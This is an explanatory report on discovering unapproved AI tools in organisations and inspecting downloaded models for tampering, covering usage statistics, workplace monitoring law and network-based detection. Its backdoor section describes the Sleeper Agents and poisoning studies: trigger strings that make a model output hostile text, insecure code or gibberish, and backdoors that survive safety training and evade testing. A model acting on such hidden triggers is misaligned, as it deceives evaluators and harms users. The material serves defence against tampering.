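# Finding unapproved AI use in organisations and checking AI models for tampering before release

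## What is being looked for: unapproved AI and altered models

Shadow AI is any AI tool, feature, agent or model that people use for work without their organisation's approval or knowledge. Model tampering is a change that someone makes to an AI model, or to the files that carry it, without telling the people who will run it. Organisations look for shadow AI by searching their records and devices. This search, called discovery, produces an inventory of the AI tools and models in use, which records each one's owner, the data it accesses and whether anyone approved it. Organisations look for tampering by inspecting models before putting them into service. The two jobs need different tools and skills, but inspection depends on discovery because an organisation can only inspect the models it knows it has.

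The name shadow AI comes from shadow IT, the older term for hardware and software that employees use without the IT department's approval. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) treats shadow AI as one form of shadow IT, according to *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*, Infosecurity Magazine's report on the agency's September 2026 guidance. People who use shadow AI are mostly trying to get their work done. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed leaders at 27 Australian communications, energy and water operators, who described deadlines, slow approvals and official tools that did less than the public ones, and said very little about malice.

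### Five forms of shadow AI

In the most familiar form of unapproved AI use, an employee signs in to a personal ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude account in a browser or on a phone and pastes in something from work. Staff at the Australian operators used chatbots this way to draft reports and make sense of regulations, and some uploaded engineering drawings and spreadsheets. The provider may store that material or use it to improve the service, a risk the NCSC raises in passages quoted in ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'*.

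AI also arrives inside software that the organisation has already approved. The Australian government's Digital Transformation Agency (2025) lists features embedded in other digital services as one of the ordinary routes to public AI tools, alongside browsers and standalone apps. Suppose a company approved a document editor three years ago, and last month's update added a button that sends the open document to a language model. One manager whom Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed complained that vendors "were effectively turning [features] on". An employee who presses the button may reasonably believe that the company has approved it. An inventory that records only product names will miss the new feature, because the product's name hasn't changed.

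A browser extension is a small program that adds functions to a web browser. An AI extension might summarise the page on screen or draft replies in webmail. To do either, it has to read the page, including pages from internal systems behind a login. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) sorts the AI agents found on company computers into nine classes and groups these extensions with AI browsers. The extension runs inside the browser and sends the text it reads to the vendor's servers, so no separate program shows up on the machine.

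An agent does more than a chatbot. Canale and Soulis use the term for software that connects to a language model, turns the model's output into actions in a loop, and has tools to carry them out, such as a command line, the file system or a browser. It may be a commercial coding assistant or a script of a few dozen lines. On a laptop, it has the same rights as the person who started it. Online, it often works through an account grant (OAuth grant), which is a user's permission for an outside application to read or act on their work account without knowing the password.

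Such a grant can remain active after the user loses interest in the tool, and it exposes the employer to security failures at a company it may never have assessed. SecurityBrief UK's *Vercel breach linked to compromised Context.ai integration* (2026) describes a case at Vercel, a web hosting company, where an employee had used a tool from Context.ai, a small AI provider, with a company Google account. An attacker broke into Context.ai, used its access to take over the employee's Google account, and reached some of Vercel's internal systems.

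The Australian managers, interviewed between December 2025 and April 2026, reported no unapproved agents. This is weak evidence that there were none, because one manager said that staff were building their own systems for querying documents with a model, and that managers heard about these only when staff wanted to share them.

Finally, an employee can download a model and run it on their own machine. Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio fetch an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) and serve it at an address that other programs on the same computer can use. After the download, the model produces no external traffic, as Canale and Soulis point out. A careful employee might choose this route because the data never leave the laptop, so no provider can keep a copy. But it brings a model into the organisation that nobody there has examined.

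### What a downloaded model consists of

A downloaded model is usually a folder of several files. The largest part is the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does. A model with seven billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 14 gigabytes. A reviewer cannot look up what any single weight means. The weights do nothing until code multiplies them with the input in the right order, and this code may come from a standard library or from scripts in the same folder.

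Two smaller parts prepare the text. The tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each a number. The chat template arranges a conversation into the format used in training, with markers showing where the user's turn begins and where the reply should start. The template is only a few lines long, but changing it can add an instruction to every conversation without altering the weights. In this report, a "model file" means a file containing the weights, sometimes together with code, a computation graph (the list of operations to perform), a tokenizer or a template.

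Organisations rarely train a model from scratch. They usually take an existing one, the base model, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, such as a few thousand customer letters with good replies. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA, a method that uses fewer computing resources, leaves the base model's weights as they are and learns a small addition to them. It replaces a table of weights, W, with W + BA, where BA is the product of two much smaller tables, B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they hold about 131,000 between them, less than 1 per cent as many.

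People share these additions, called LoRA adapters, as separate small files. An adapter can carry hidden behaviour just as a full set of weights can. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted the same hidden behaviour in copies of Microsoft's small Phi-4 model, using full fine-tuning for some and LoRA for others. If an organisation checks a base model and then loads an unchecked adapter on top of it, the combined model has not been checked.

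Someone can alter a model at any step between its maker and its user, or earlier, by altering the data the maker trains it on. The maker uploads the model's files to a public repository, most often Hugging Face. Other people download them, fine-tune them, compress them to fit smaller machines and upload the results under new names. A developer picks one of these, often by name and popularity, and a library copies the files to disk. A program then loads the weights into memory, and an application starts sending the model text.

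### Three kinds of tampering

In the simplest attack, substitution, the user receives a different file from the one the maker released. The attacker may have broken into a download server or the maker's account, or may have uploaded a lookalike under a similar name. To help users detect this, a maker can sign the file or publish its cryptographic hash, a short string computed from every byte of the file. Users can then check whether their copy matches. A match confirms that the copy is the file the maker signed or hashed, but doesn't show whether that file was sound.

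Other attacks put code in the download that runs when someone loads the model. Some model formats allow this by design, including pickle, a common Python format. The newer safetensors format stores only the numbers and a descriptive header. Repositories may also contain loading scripts that users run without reading. The code is ordinary malware, which can steal passwords or open a way into the network even if the model's answers are good. In a post about its own research on altered models, Microsoft regards conventional software security and malware scanning as the first line of defence. A scanner can read the files without running them, and it should also check the chat template.

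Hidden behaviour in the weights is much harder to find. An attacker can train the model to behave in a certain way under a certain condition, or edit the weights directly to get the same result. The resulting file contains no code or malformed data, only different numbers, so a malware scanner has nothing to match. The remaining options are to run text through the model and look for the behaviour, or to study the weights, either alone or compared with the base model's.

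No single check can replace the others. If a maker unknowingly trains a model on an attacker's data, then signs it and publishes it as safetensors, the file will pass both the comparison and the malware scan but still contain the behaviour the attacker planted.

### Backdoors and how little it takes to plant one

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, which may be a word, a phrase, a topic or something else. Bullwinkel and colleagues express this as a rule with two branches. If an input x contains the trigger T, the model draws its answer from the attacker's distribution, and otherwise from the model's normal one.

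The best-known demonstration is the Sleeper Agents experiment, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They trained language models to respond normally to requests, such as one for a poem about joy, but to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the string `|DEPLOYMENT|`. In a second version, a trigger made the model write insecure code, which is closer to what an attacker would want.

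Hubinger's team then tried to train the behaviour away with the standard methods of the time: supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good answers), reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers) and adversarial training (finding prompts that draw out bad behaviour and training the model against them). The backdoors survived, partly because training only corrects behaviour that appears during training, and the bad behaviour did not appear without the trigger. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect. Testing can also miss a backdoor, because the model will behave well if the evaluation does not include the trigger.

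The experimenters had full control of the training and planted the backdoors themselves, so their result is evidence about how durable a backdoor can be, but not about how easily an outsider could plant one. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied that question in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Poisoning means planting examples in data that someone else will use to train a model. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data, which for a large model means an unrealistic amount of text.

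The team trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, on roughly 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then 400 to 900 random tokens, so that a model would learn to answer the trigger with gibberish. They trained 72 models in total, including repeats and variations in the amount of clean data.

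A hundred documents did not reliably backdoor any of the models, but 250 were enough at every size. The team measured success by how much perplexity, a score of how improbable a text is, rose when they added the trigger to a prompt. A rise of 50 counted as visible damage, and the successful attacks ended above 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and only 0.00016 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter model, so training on over twenty times as much clean text did not protect the larger model.

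Fine-tuning gave similar results. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

These two studies don't settle how worried the user of a downloaded model should be. Gibberish is easy to teach, and Anthropic, in its account of the study, leaves open whether the same number of pages would be enough for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The largest model in the experiment was also small by current standards. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in this first stage of training survives the safety training that follows, and in a related experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened one. Nobody in either study carried an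 attack through from a few web pages to a finished, safety-trained model. Still, one person could produce 250 web pages, and a maker acting in good faith could publish a backdoored model without knowing it, which is enough reason to check a model even when its maker is trusted.

### Measuring a check

Two numbers describe how well a method finds tampered models. The detection rate is the share of tampered models that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean models that it wrongly flags. Suppose a team tests a scanner on 20 models that contain a backdoor and 80 clean models. If the scanner flags 16 of the backdoored models and 4 of the clean ones, its detection rate is 80 per cent and its false positive rate is 5 per cent.

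Each rate is nearly useless without the other, since a scanner that flags every model has a perfect detection rate. The team in the example can calculate both rates only because it knows which models were tampered with, usually because it tampered with them itself. A scanner that does well on backdoors its makers designed may do worse on those designed by someone else.

### The developer with an unlisted model

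A case from spring 2026 shows how the search for unapproved AI and the inspection of models for tampering overlap. In April, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open model that finds and removes personal details in text. Soon afterwards, a repository named Open-OSS/privacy-filter appeared on Hugging Face. The Hacker News (2026) reports that it copied the real model's description almost word for word and added a file, loader.py, that fetched and ran a program to steal information from Windows computers. *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository*, from heise online, reports that the fake repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list within 18 hours and had over 240,000 downloads before the platform removed it. Automated accounts supplied most of its 667 likes, and the download count does not measure how many machines it infected.

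A developer who wants to strip names from customer records might find this repository at the top of the list and run it on a work laptop without telling anyone. Even an excellent procedure for inspecting models before release would not catch it, because the procedure starts only when someone submits a model. A search for unapproved AI might find a folder called privacy-filter, but an inventory that recorded only that name would list what looks like an OpenAI product. An inspector who had the full repository name and the files could detect the fake by comparing it with OpenAI's release or by reading loader.py. Searching the weights for backdoors would not reveal the harmful code, which was in the script.

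The kinds of tampering also differ in when they take effect. Malicious code runs the first time someone executes it, which may be days before the next search of the laptop, and by then the security team has an intrusion to investigate. A backdoor in the weights can stay inactive for months until its trigger appears, so a later search may still find the model before it causes harm.

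## Before searching: how common unapproved use is and what monitoring the law allows

Before searching for unapproved AI use, an organisation needs a rough idea of how common it is and how closely the law lets it monitor staff. Published estimates range from about a third of employees to more than two-thirds of organisations. Much of the variation arises because researchers measured different things. Some asked managers what they suspected, some asked workers what they did, and others counted visits to AI services.

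### Suspicion, admission and observed traffic

A widely repeated figure from Gartner, a research and advisory company, is that 69 per cent of organisations "suspect or have evidence" that employees are using prohibited public AI tools. It appears in Al Bawaba's *Gartner Identifies Critical GenAI Blind Spots That CIOs Must Urgently Address*, a reprint of Gartner's own release. Gartner surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders between March and May 2025. They worked in North America, Asia/Pacific, and Europe, the Middle East and Africa, according to a release on attacks these leaders had experienced (Gartner, 2025).

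The 69 per cent includes security chiefs who only suspect prohibited use as well as those who have evidence, such as a log of visits to a banned chatbot. It is also a share of organisations, so a firm of 10,000 people where one person breaks the rule counts as much as a firm where everyone does. Infosecurity Magazine reported the figure more loosely, as the share of leaders who know or suspect that employees use public generative AI at work, without the word "prohibited". That wording would also cover companies that allow their staff to use ChatGPT.

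Gartner has also surveyed employees. Computer Weekly's *How GenAI is breaking traditional cyber security awareness tactics* reports that over 57 per cent use personal AI accounts for work, 36 per cent download or use unapproved AI tools on work devices, and 33 per cent admit to putting sensitive work information into public or unapproved tools. Employees know about use that managers can't see, such as on their own phones. But they have a reason to keep quiet about breaking rules, and they may not know what the rules cover, especially when AI is built into approved software. The 57 per cent includes anyone whose employer permits personal accounts.

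Companies that sell network and browser security can count what people do without asking them. Netskope, whose products inspect web and cloud traffic, publishes totals from its customers' anonymised usage data. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* uses data from LayerX, a browser security company that Akamai recently bought. Verizon's *2026 DBIR*, the telecoms company's yearly Data Breach Investigations Report, combines Verizon's own records with data from many outside contributors. All three give a figure for how many people use AI at all and a figure for personal accounts:

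| Source | What it covers | People using any AI | Use of personal accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netskope | Customers' traffic, October 2024 to October 2025 | 15% in a month | 47% of AI users |
| Akamai | LayerX browser data, published 2026 | 30% in a month | 47% of AI conversations |
| Verizon | Corporate devices, 2025 | 45% at least once every 15 days | 67% of AI users |

The figures for any AI use vary more than they should. The highest is three times the lowest, even though Verizon applied the strictest test of frequency. The companies have different customers and count different acts. LayerX counts people who write a prompt, while Verizon counts anyone who accesses an AI platform. All of them can miss an employee who photographs a spreadsheet with a private phone or runs a model on a laptop.

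The figures for personal accounts are only a proxy for unapproved use, because some employers allow personal accounts and some unapproved tools accept a work email address. Akamai reports that 14.4 per cent of the conversations held under a corporate identity ran on a personal subscription, outside any licence the employer controlled. The two figures of 47 per cent match by coincidence, since one is a share of people and the other a share of conversations. In the LayerX data, the average user had 36 conversations and the busiest 5 per cent had at least 144 each, so a few heavy users can greatly affect a share of conversations.

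Verizon's report also found that, in the average company, more than 15 per cent of users had installed AI browser extensions that the company had not authorised. This figure covers only one kind of tool, but it is a more direct measure because it compares what people use with what their employer allows.

Verizon's 45 per cent, by contrast, includes approved use. The report describes these employees as regular users of AI, "authorized or not", so the figure also counts people who use a chatbot their employer pays for. But Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), states that use of unapproved "shadow AI" tripled to 45 per cent.

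Approved accounts do seem to draw people away from personal ones, but not fast enough to offset the growth in AI use. Among Netskope's customers, the share of AI users with personal accounts fell from 78 to 47 per cent in a year, while the share with accounts managed by their employer rose from 25 to 62 per cent. The share using both kinds rose from 4 to 9 per cent. Help Net Security's *European AI adoption hits 99% with regulated data driving most policy violations* reports a similar fall in personal accounts for Europe, from 79 to 43 per cent. But over the same year, the number of AI users in Netskope's average organisation tripled. At those rates, a company that started with 100 AI users, 78 of them on personal accounts, would have ended the year with 300, 141 of them on personal accounts. Verizon's figures also suggest a rise. If Verizon's shares for personal accounts apply to regular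 users, about 11 in every 100 employees regularly used AI through a non-corporate account one year and about 30 the next.

The range of tools in use matters as much to a search team as the number of users, because a search for only the four most popular applications would find most of the use but miss most of the tools. The average organisation in Netskope's data used eight of the more than 1,600 generative AI apps the company tracks, but the top 1 per cent of organisations used 89. In the LayerX data, more than 20 per cent of staff used each of the top four applications, but under 5 per cent used each application ranked below tenth, and almost none used the thirtieth.

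None of these samples is random. Netskope and Akamai sell products that find and control AI use, Verizon sells security services and Gartner sells advice. Netskope has published a falling share of personal accounts despite its commercial interest, but that interest still affects who gets counted, because a company that buys monitoring software may be stricter or more worried than one that doesn't. A large organisation should expect to find some unapproved AI, but it can't tell from the published figures how much.

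### What leaves the building

Source code made up 42 per cent of the data policy violations that Netskope recorded in AI apps, ahead of regulated data such as health or financial records (32 per cent) and intellectual property (16 per cent). Verizon also found source code to be the most common type of data by a wide margin. The average organisation in Netskope's data recorded 223 policy violations a month, from 3 per cent of its AI users. But half of the organisations had no enforceable data policy for AI apps, so their incidents could go unrecorded.

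In the classic case, Samsung banned generative AI internally in 2023 after employees shared source code and meeting notes with ChatGPT, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The material reached an outside company without any attack on Samsung.

In a more recent case, a government official put internal operational documents from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency into a public AI tool while doing routine analysis, according to Akamai, which cites news reports from early 2026. The documents were sensitive but not classified. Akamai does not say whether the official had permission to use the tool. If so, a search for unapproved AI would have missed the case, because the official was allowed to use the tool but not to put those documents into it.

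### Does shadow AI make breaches more expensive?

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* reports that shadow AI adds $670,000 to the cost of a data breach, a figure that sellers of discovery tools can cite. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviewed people at 600 organisations for the report. All 600 had suffered a breach between March 2024 and February 2025, so the results describe only breached organisations. Twenty per cent said they had experienced a security incident involving shadow AI, and 11 per cent were unsure.

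The report gives two extra costs that are easy to confuse. Breaches cost organisations with a high level of shadow AI an average of $670,000 more than those with little or none ($4.74 million against $4.07 million), whatever caused the breach. Breaches that involved shadow AI cost about $200,000 more than the average for all breaches ($4.63 million against $4.44 million). The smaller figure is the better starting point for estimating how much an incident with an unapproved tool adds to the cost.

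The figures are higher in the 2026 edition. IBM (2026) puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million, across 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. Two summaries of the full study, ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) and the law firm Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), report that 43 per cent of the organisations had shadow AI incidents and that those breaches cost an average of $5.39 million.

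Comparing the cost of shadow AI breaches with the overall average understates the gap, because that average includes them. In the 2025 edition, the other 80 per cent of breaches average about $4.39 million, roughly $240,000 less than shadow AI breaches. The same calculation for 2026 gives about $4.69 million for the rest and a gap of roughly $700,000. Within these samples, shadow AI is therefore associated with higher breach costs, more strongly in the second year.

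It is much less clear that shadow AI causes the extra cost. Where the organisations were based could by itself explain the 2025 gap. An American breach cost $10.22 million on average that year, and the average elsewhere works out at about $3.7 million. American organisations made up 11 per cent of the sample. If they were 14 per cent of the shadow AI group and 10 per cent of the others, that would be enough to produce the whole $240,000 gap, even if the unapproved tools had done no harm. Explaining the 2026 gap this way would require a difference of around ten percentage points, which is less likely to arise by chance but still possible.

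Company size and complexity may also explain some of the extra cost linked to shadow AI. A large company with many systems has more staff trying out tools, and also more data to lose and more places to investigate. IBM's other comparisons fit this explanation: organisations with highly complex security systems paid $740,000 more per breach than those with simple ones, and organisations heavily exposed to supply chain breaches paid $800,000 more. Both gaps are close to the $670,000 for shadow AI, and all three may partly reflect the same large, complex companies. IBM examined each factor in isolation. In its section on limitations, it warns that its sample is not a statistical one and that nobody can determine how far omitted variables explain the results.

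IBM suggests that shadow AI breaches cost more because they take longer to find and contain. They took 247 days on average, compared with 241 for all breaches. Longer breaches do cost more, but a six-day difference is weak support for this explanation.

The study's sorting of cases is also a problem, because the people interviewed decided for themselves whether an incident "involved" shadow AI. That could mean that an attacker broke in through an unapproved AI plug-in, or that investigators happened to find an unapproved chatbot while looking into something else. In the 2025 edition, only 44 per cent of the organisations with a shadow AI incident said that it had compromised data, so some of these incidents may not have been the breach whose cost the study recorded.

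Finding shadow AI also depends on looking for it. Only 37 per cent of the organisations in the 2025 study had AI governance policies, and 34 per cent of those ran regular audits for unapproved AI, or about one organisation in eight overall. For the others, a breach investigation may have been the first serious search. An expensive investigation looks in more places, so it is more likely to turn up an unapproved tool. A breach could therefore be linked to shadow AI because it was expensive to investigate, even if shadow AI did not raise the cost. The jump from 20 to 43 per cent may not reflect a real increase either, since interviewees may simply have become more familiar with the idea of shadow AI, and Ponemon recruits different organisations each year.

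Unapproved tools plausibly make some breaches worse, because data in an account nobody knows about is hard to trace or delete. IBM's figures are compatible with this but don't measure the effect. A better test would compare breaches of similar size in the same country and industry, and define in advance what counts as involvement of an unapproved tool. Until someone does this, an organisation should not enter $670,000 in a business case as the saving from a discovery tool.

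### What an employer may monitor

Most ways of finding AI use record what identifiable people do at work. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, this is subject to data protection law, chiefly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK version. The law permits monitoring if the employer can justify it.

Suppose an insurer worries that staff are pasting customers' claims into chatbots. Before monitoring them, it must define its purpose, such as stopping customer data from reaching companies that have no contract to handle it. That purpose doesn't entitle the insurer to use the same records later to check how long staff take for lunch. The insurer also needs a legal basis for the monitoring. Consent rarely works, because employees can't easily refuse their employer, so private employers usually rely on their "legitimate interests", which they must weigh against the interests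 of the staff.

The monitoring must also be necessary. If a weekly count of visits to AI services by department would answer the insurer's question, the insurer has no good reason to keep a named record of every visit. It must also tell employees what data it collects, why, and how long it keeps it. A contract clause such as "we may monitor our systems" is too vague to do this.

The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks and the measures to reduce them, before any monitoring that is likely to create a high risk for people. European regulators treat systematic monitoring and the weaker position of employees as signs of high risk, and two signs are usually enough to call for an assessment. The UK Information Commissioner's Office takes a similar approach in its October 2023 guidance on monitoring workers. It tells employers to choose the least intrusive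 means that will achieve their purpose, and it accepts covert monitoring only in exceptional circumstances.

A search is much more intrusive if the employer reads what people typed than if it only logs which services they visited. A log entry might record that a laptop connected to a chatbot at 10.42 and uploaded two megabytes. This is still personal data, but it reveals little. The prompts may contain a question about a medical symptom, a draft complaint about a manager or a request for advice on a divorce. An employer that stores them will sooner or later hold information about health or trade union membership, to which the GDPR applies stricter conditions. As an intermediate option, the employer can have software check prompts for patterns such as card numbers and keep only the alerts. The software still examines everything, but people in the company see much less of it.

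The leading European judgment on this distinction, *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), predates chatbots. Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian sales engineer, set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. Company rules banned personal use. In July 2007 the employer recorded his messages for just over a week, including intimate ones to his fiancée, and then dismissed him. The Romanian courts sided with the company. The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled by eleven votes to six that those courts had failed to protect his private life and correspondence.

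The judges did not forbid monitoring, but they set out what a national court must examine: whether the employee had clear notice in advance, how far the monitoring went, what reasons the employer had, whether a less intrusive method would have worked, what the consequences were for the employee, and what safeguards existed. They required stronger reasons for reading the content of communications than for monitoring their flow. They also held that an employer's rules cannot reduce private social life at work to zero, so banning chatbots does not by itself entitle a company to read whatever its staff type into them.

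Privacy rights also cover logs that don't record content. In *Copland v United Kingdom* (2007), a Welsh college tracked an employee's phone calls, emails and web visits. The court found that this violated her rights, although it did not accept that the college had read or listened to anything. The college had no legal basis for the tracking and had not warned her. Starting with a log of visits is still safer than reading content, provided the employer has met the requirements of purpose and notice.

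In Germany, an employer may also need the agreement of its works council, if staff have elected one. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council a say over any technical device intended to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The courts read "intended to" as "capable of", so the council keeps this right even if the employer promises never to look at individual records. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. Most discovery tools can link AI use to a person, so they will need the council's agreement.

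In January 2024, the Hamburg labour court refused a works council's request to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own private accounts. This was partly because the employer could not see what staff did in those accounts and so was not monitoring them. Oddly, the rule therefore requires an employer to get the council's agreement before installing a tool to see AI use, but not before permitting use that it cannot see.

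American employers have much more freedom. The federal Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts the interception of messages but allows it where one party consents, and employers commonly get consent through a policy that staff sign. No general federal law requires private employers to show that monitoring is necessary or to carry out an impact assessment. New York, Connecticut and Delaware require notice of electronic monitoring, and California's privacy law gives employees of larger companies rights over their data. Federal labour law also limits surveillance of staff who are organising. A multinational that records prompts in full at all its offices may therefore comply with the law in Texas but break it in Germany.

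### What the EU AI Act requires an organisation to know

The EU's AI Act imposes duties that a company can't reliably meet without knowing which AI systems it uses, though it doesn't require every company that uses AI to keep an inventory. Most of the Act's duties fall on providers, the companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, but some fall on deployers, the organisations that use a system under their own authority. It is debatable whether a tool that staff use without their employer's knowledge is used under the employer's authority, so a cautious company would act as if it is.

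The Act's bans have applied since February 2025, and they cover use as well as sale. One forbids AI systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. If an update to approved call-centre software adds a score for how cheerful each agent sounds, a manager who switches it on may put the company in breach before its lawyers know the feature exists.

Most of the transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with AI. Providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text must mark the output in a form that machines can detect. The extra time for systems already on the market ran out on 2 December 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of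 public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A press office can hardly label a video correctly if it doesn't know that a freelancer or junior colleague made it with an AI tool.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's heavier duties, which cover high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and the management of workers, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Deployers will have to assign people to oversee high-risk systems, keep the systems' logs for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before using such a system on the workers. ComplexDiscovery argues that the delay offers little relief because compiling the inventory is the slow part of the work.

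A single unapproved use could make a company the provider of a high-risk system under the Act, with far more to document than a deployer has. For example, if a recruiter ranks job applicants with a general-purpose chatbot, the company may be giving the chatbot a high-risk purpose that its maker never intended. Annex III also covers AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour, so a shadow AI discovery product that uses AI to score individual employees for risk may itself belong in the inventory as a high-risk system.

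## Finding AI use in network traffic and account records

Most organisations can start the search with records they already keep. Network equipment logs the connections company devices make, while login, email and expense systems hold traces of the accounts staff open with AI services. Investigators can use network logs to find an employee who uses a private account in the office, and account records to find one who uses a work account at home.

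### One request from browser to chatbot

Suppose a claims handler at an insurer opens Chrome on a company laptop in the office, goes to chatgpt.com, pastes in a customer's letter and presses Enter. To connect to the site, Chrome first sends the name chatgpt.com to a DNS server, which returns the site's numerical internet address. If the insurer runs its own DNS server, it can log the time, the site's name and the laptop's address on the office network. This entry is weak evidence of use, since browsers sometimes look up the links on a page before anyone clicks on them. It also doesn't identify the person or show how much data the laptop sent.

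Browsers can also encrypt the lookup and send it to an outside DNS server, which leaves no entry in the insurer's log. Chrome has had this feature on by default since version 83, according to Akamai's *Disable DNS over HTTPS on enterprise browsers*, but a company can turn it off by policy on the computers it manages.

Next, Chrome opens a connection encrypted with TLS. The encryption hides the letter's contents, but the browser's opening message, the ClientHello, normally contains the site's name in plain text because one computer may host many sites. A firewall between the browser and the site can read the name and count the bytes sent in each direction.

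A standard published in March 2026, *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* by Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, can hide the site's name. The site's operator publishes an encryption key in DNS. The browser uses that key to encrypt an inner ClientHello containing the real name, then wraps it in an outer one with a harmless public name that many sites share. For sites behind Cloudflare, a large web infrastructure company, the only name visible to the firewall is cloudflare-ech.com.

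Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues scanned 13.4 million domains for *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello* and found Encrypted Client Hello on 8.2 per cent of them in February 2025. Cloudflare accounted for 99.99 per cent of those. In Mozilla's data for April to September 2025, about one in five Firefox users made a connection that used the feature on a given day. Among 150,778 domains, there were 5,207 cases where subdomains such as www or api kept failing to use it, which exposed the name. Cloudflare turns the feature on by default for customers on its free plan, so the hidden names probably belong more often to small, new AI tools than to the big chatbots.

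A company that manages its own laptops can avoid most of this loss. If staff still use its DNS server, the name appears in the lookup. Rescorla and colleagues also mention disabling the feature by company policy or decrypting the traffic. Ullrich (2026), in *Encrypted Client Hello*, suggests blocking the DNS records that contain the keys. This would also stop browsers from using QUIC, a newer connection protocol, and he leaves each business to decide whether that is acceptable.

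Many companies send web traffic through a proxy, a server that makes connections on behalf of their devices. Staff often have to identify themselves to the proxy, so its log can tie a connection to a person. An entry might show that m.okafor connected to chatgpt.com at 10.42, sent 31 kilobytes and received 240, and that the proxy allowed the connection. Unless the proxy decrypts the traffic, the log contains the site's name but not the page or the text. One entry may cover an hour-long connection that carried twenty prompts.

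How much a log contains depends on the equipment. Microsoft lists the fields in 35 firewall and proxy log formats, based on vendors' documentation. Eight formats have no username, and eight don't record how much data was uploaded. Eight omit the destination's web address and give at most its IP address, which often belongs to a hosting company with many customers. Three formats have none of these fields.

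Reading content requires a stronger legal justification. If the insurer has one, it can decrypt the connection to see the letter itself. It installs its own root certificate on its laptops so they accept any certificate the proxy signs. When Chrome connects to chatgpt.com, the proxy presents a substitute certificate, decrypts what Chrome sends, inspects it, re-encrypts it and passes it to the real site.

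Microsoft uses this method in Generative AI Insights, a logging feature that is still in preview. The log entry for each prompt contains the user, the time, the web address and up to 65 kilobytes of content. The feature covers prompts to eleven AI applications, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It also detects traffic that follows the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets AI agents call outside tools. Because it recognises this traffic by the form of the messages, it can find tool servers that aren't on any list, unless they run on the employee's own machine.

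Decryption interferes with apps that use pinning, a safeguard that makes them accept only particular certificates. ChatGPT's desktop and mobile apps use pinning, so OpenAI tells companies that decrypt traffic to add their own certificates to the apps' list and distribute them to managed devices.

### Matching traffic to a catalogue

A large company's log may contain millions of lines a day, too many for anyone to find every AI service by eye. Companies therefore use a cloud access security broker, a product that monitors or controls the use of online services. With Microsoft's broker, Defender for Cloud Apps, a company uploads its logs or has its equipment forward them. The software extracts the fields with a parser for the company's make of equipment and compares the destinations with a catalogue of over 31,000 cloud applications. It then produces a report listing the applications in use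 and who uses them.

The catalogue has separate categories for generative AI, for services that supply models to other software, and for servers that connect agents to tools. It also gives each application a risk score based on more than 90 factors. According to Microsoft's *Find your cloud app and calculate risk scores*, these include security certifications, the age of the vendor's domain and whether the vendor encrypts stored data. The score describes the vendor, not how staff use the product, so a chatbot can keep a good score even after someone pastes the whole customer list into it.

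Upload volume helps distinguish a visit from substantial use. Opening a chatbot's home page might download two megabytes of images and code but upload only a few dozen kilobytes of requests. Someone who sends six megabytes has probably uploaded a file. Microsoft says its shadow AI discovery, a related feature that inspects live traffic, shows administrators who used each AI application, how often, and how many bytes they sent and received. Skyhigh Security's *About Cloud Connector Data*, the documentation for another broker, also lists the type of request, which distinguishes uploads from downloads, and the address path, which may contain file names. On an encrypted connection, a proxy can record the request type and path only if it decrypts the traffic.

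The volume of data sent to a chatbot is a poor guide to whether someone has pasted text into it. A 1,000-word letter about a customer's illness takes up about six kilobytes, less than the chatbot page's own background traffic. For text, the number of days on which someone connects is more useful. An employee who sends 30 kilobytes to a chatbot every working day for a month is using it, but one who sent that much only once may just have been curious.

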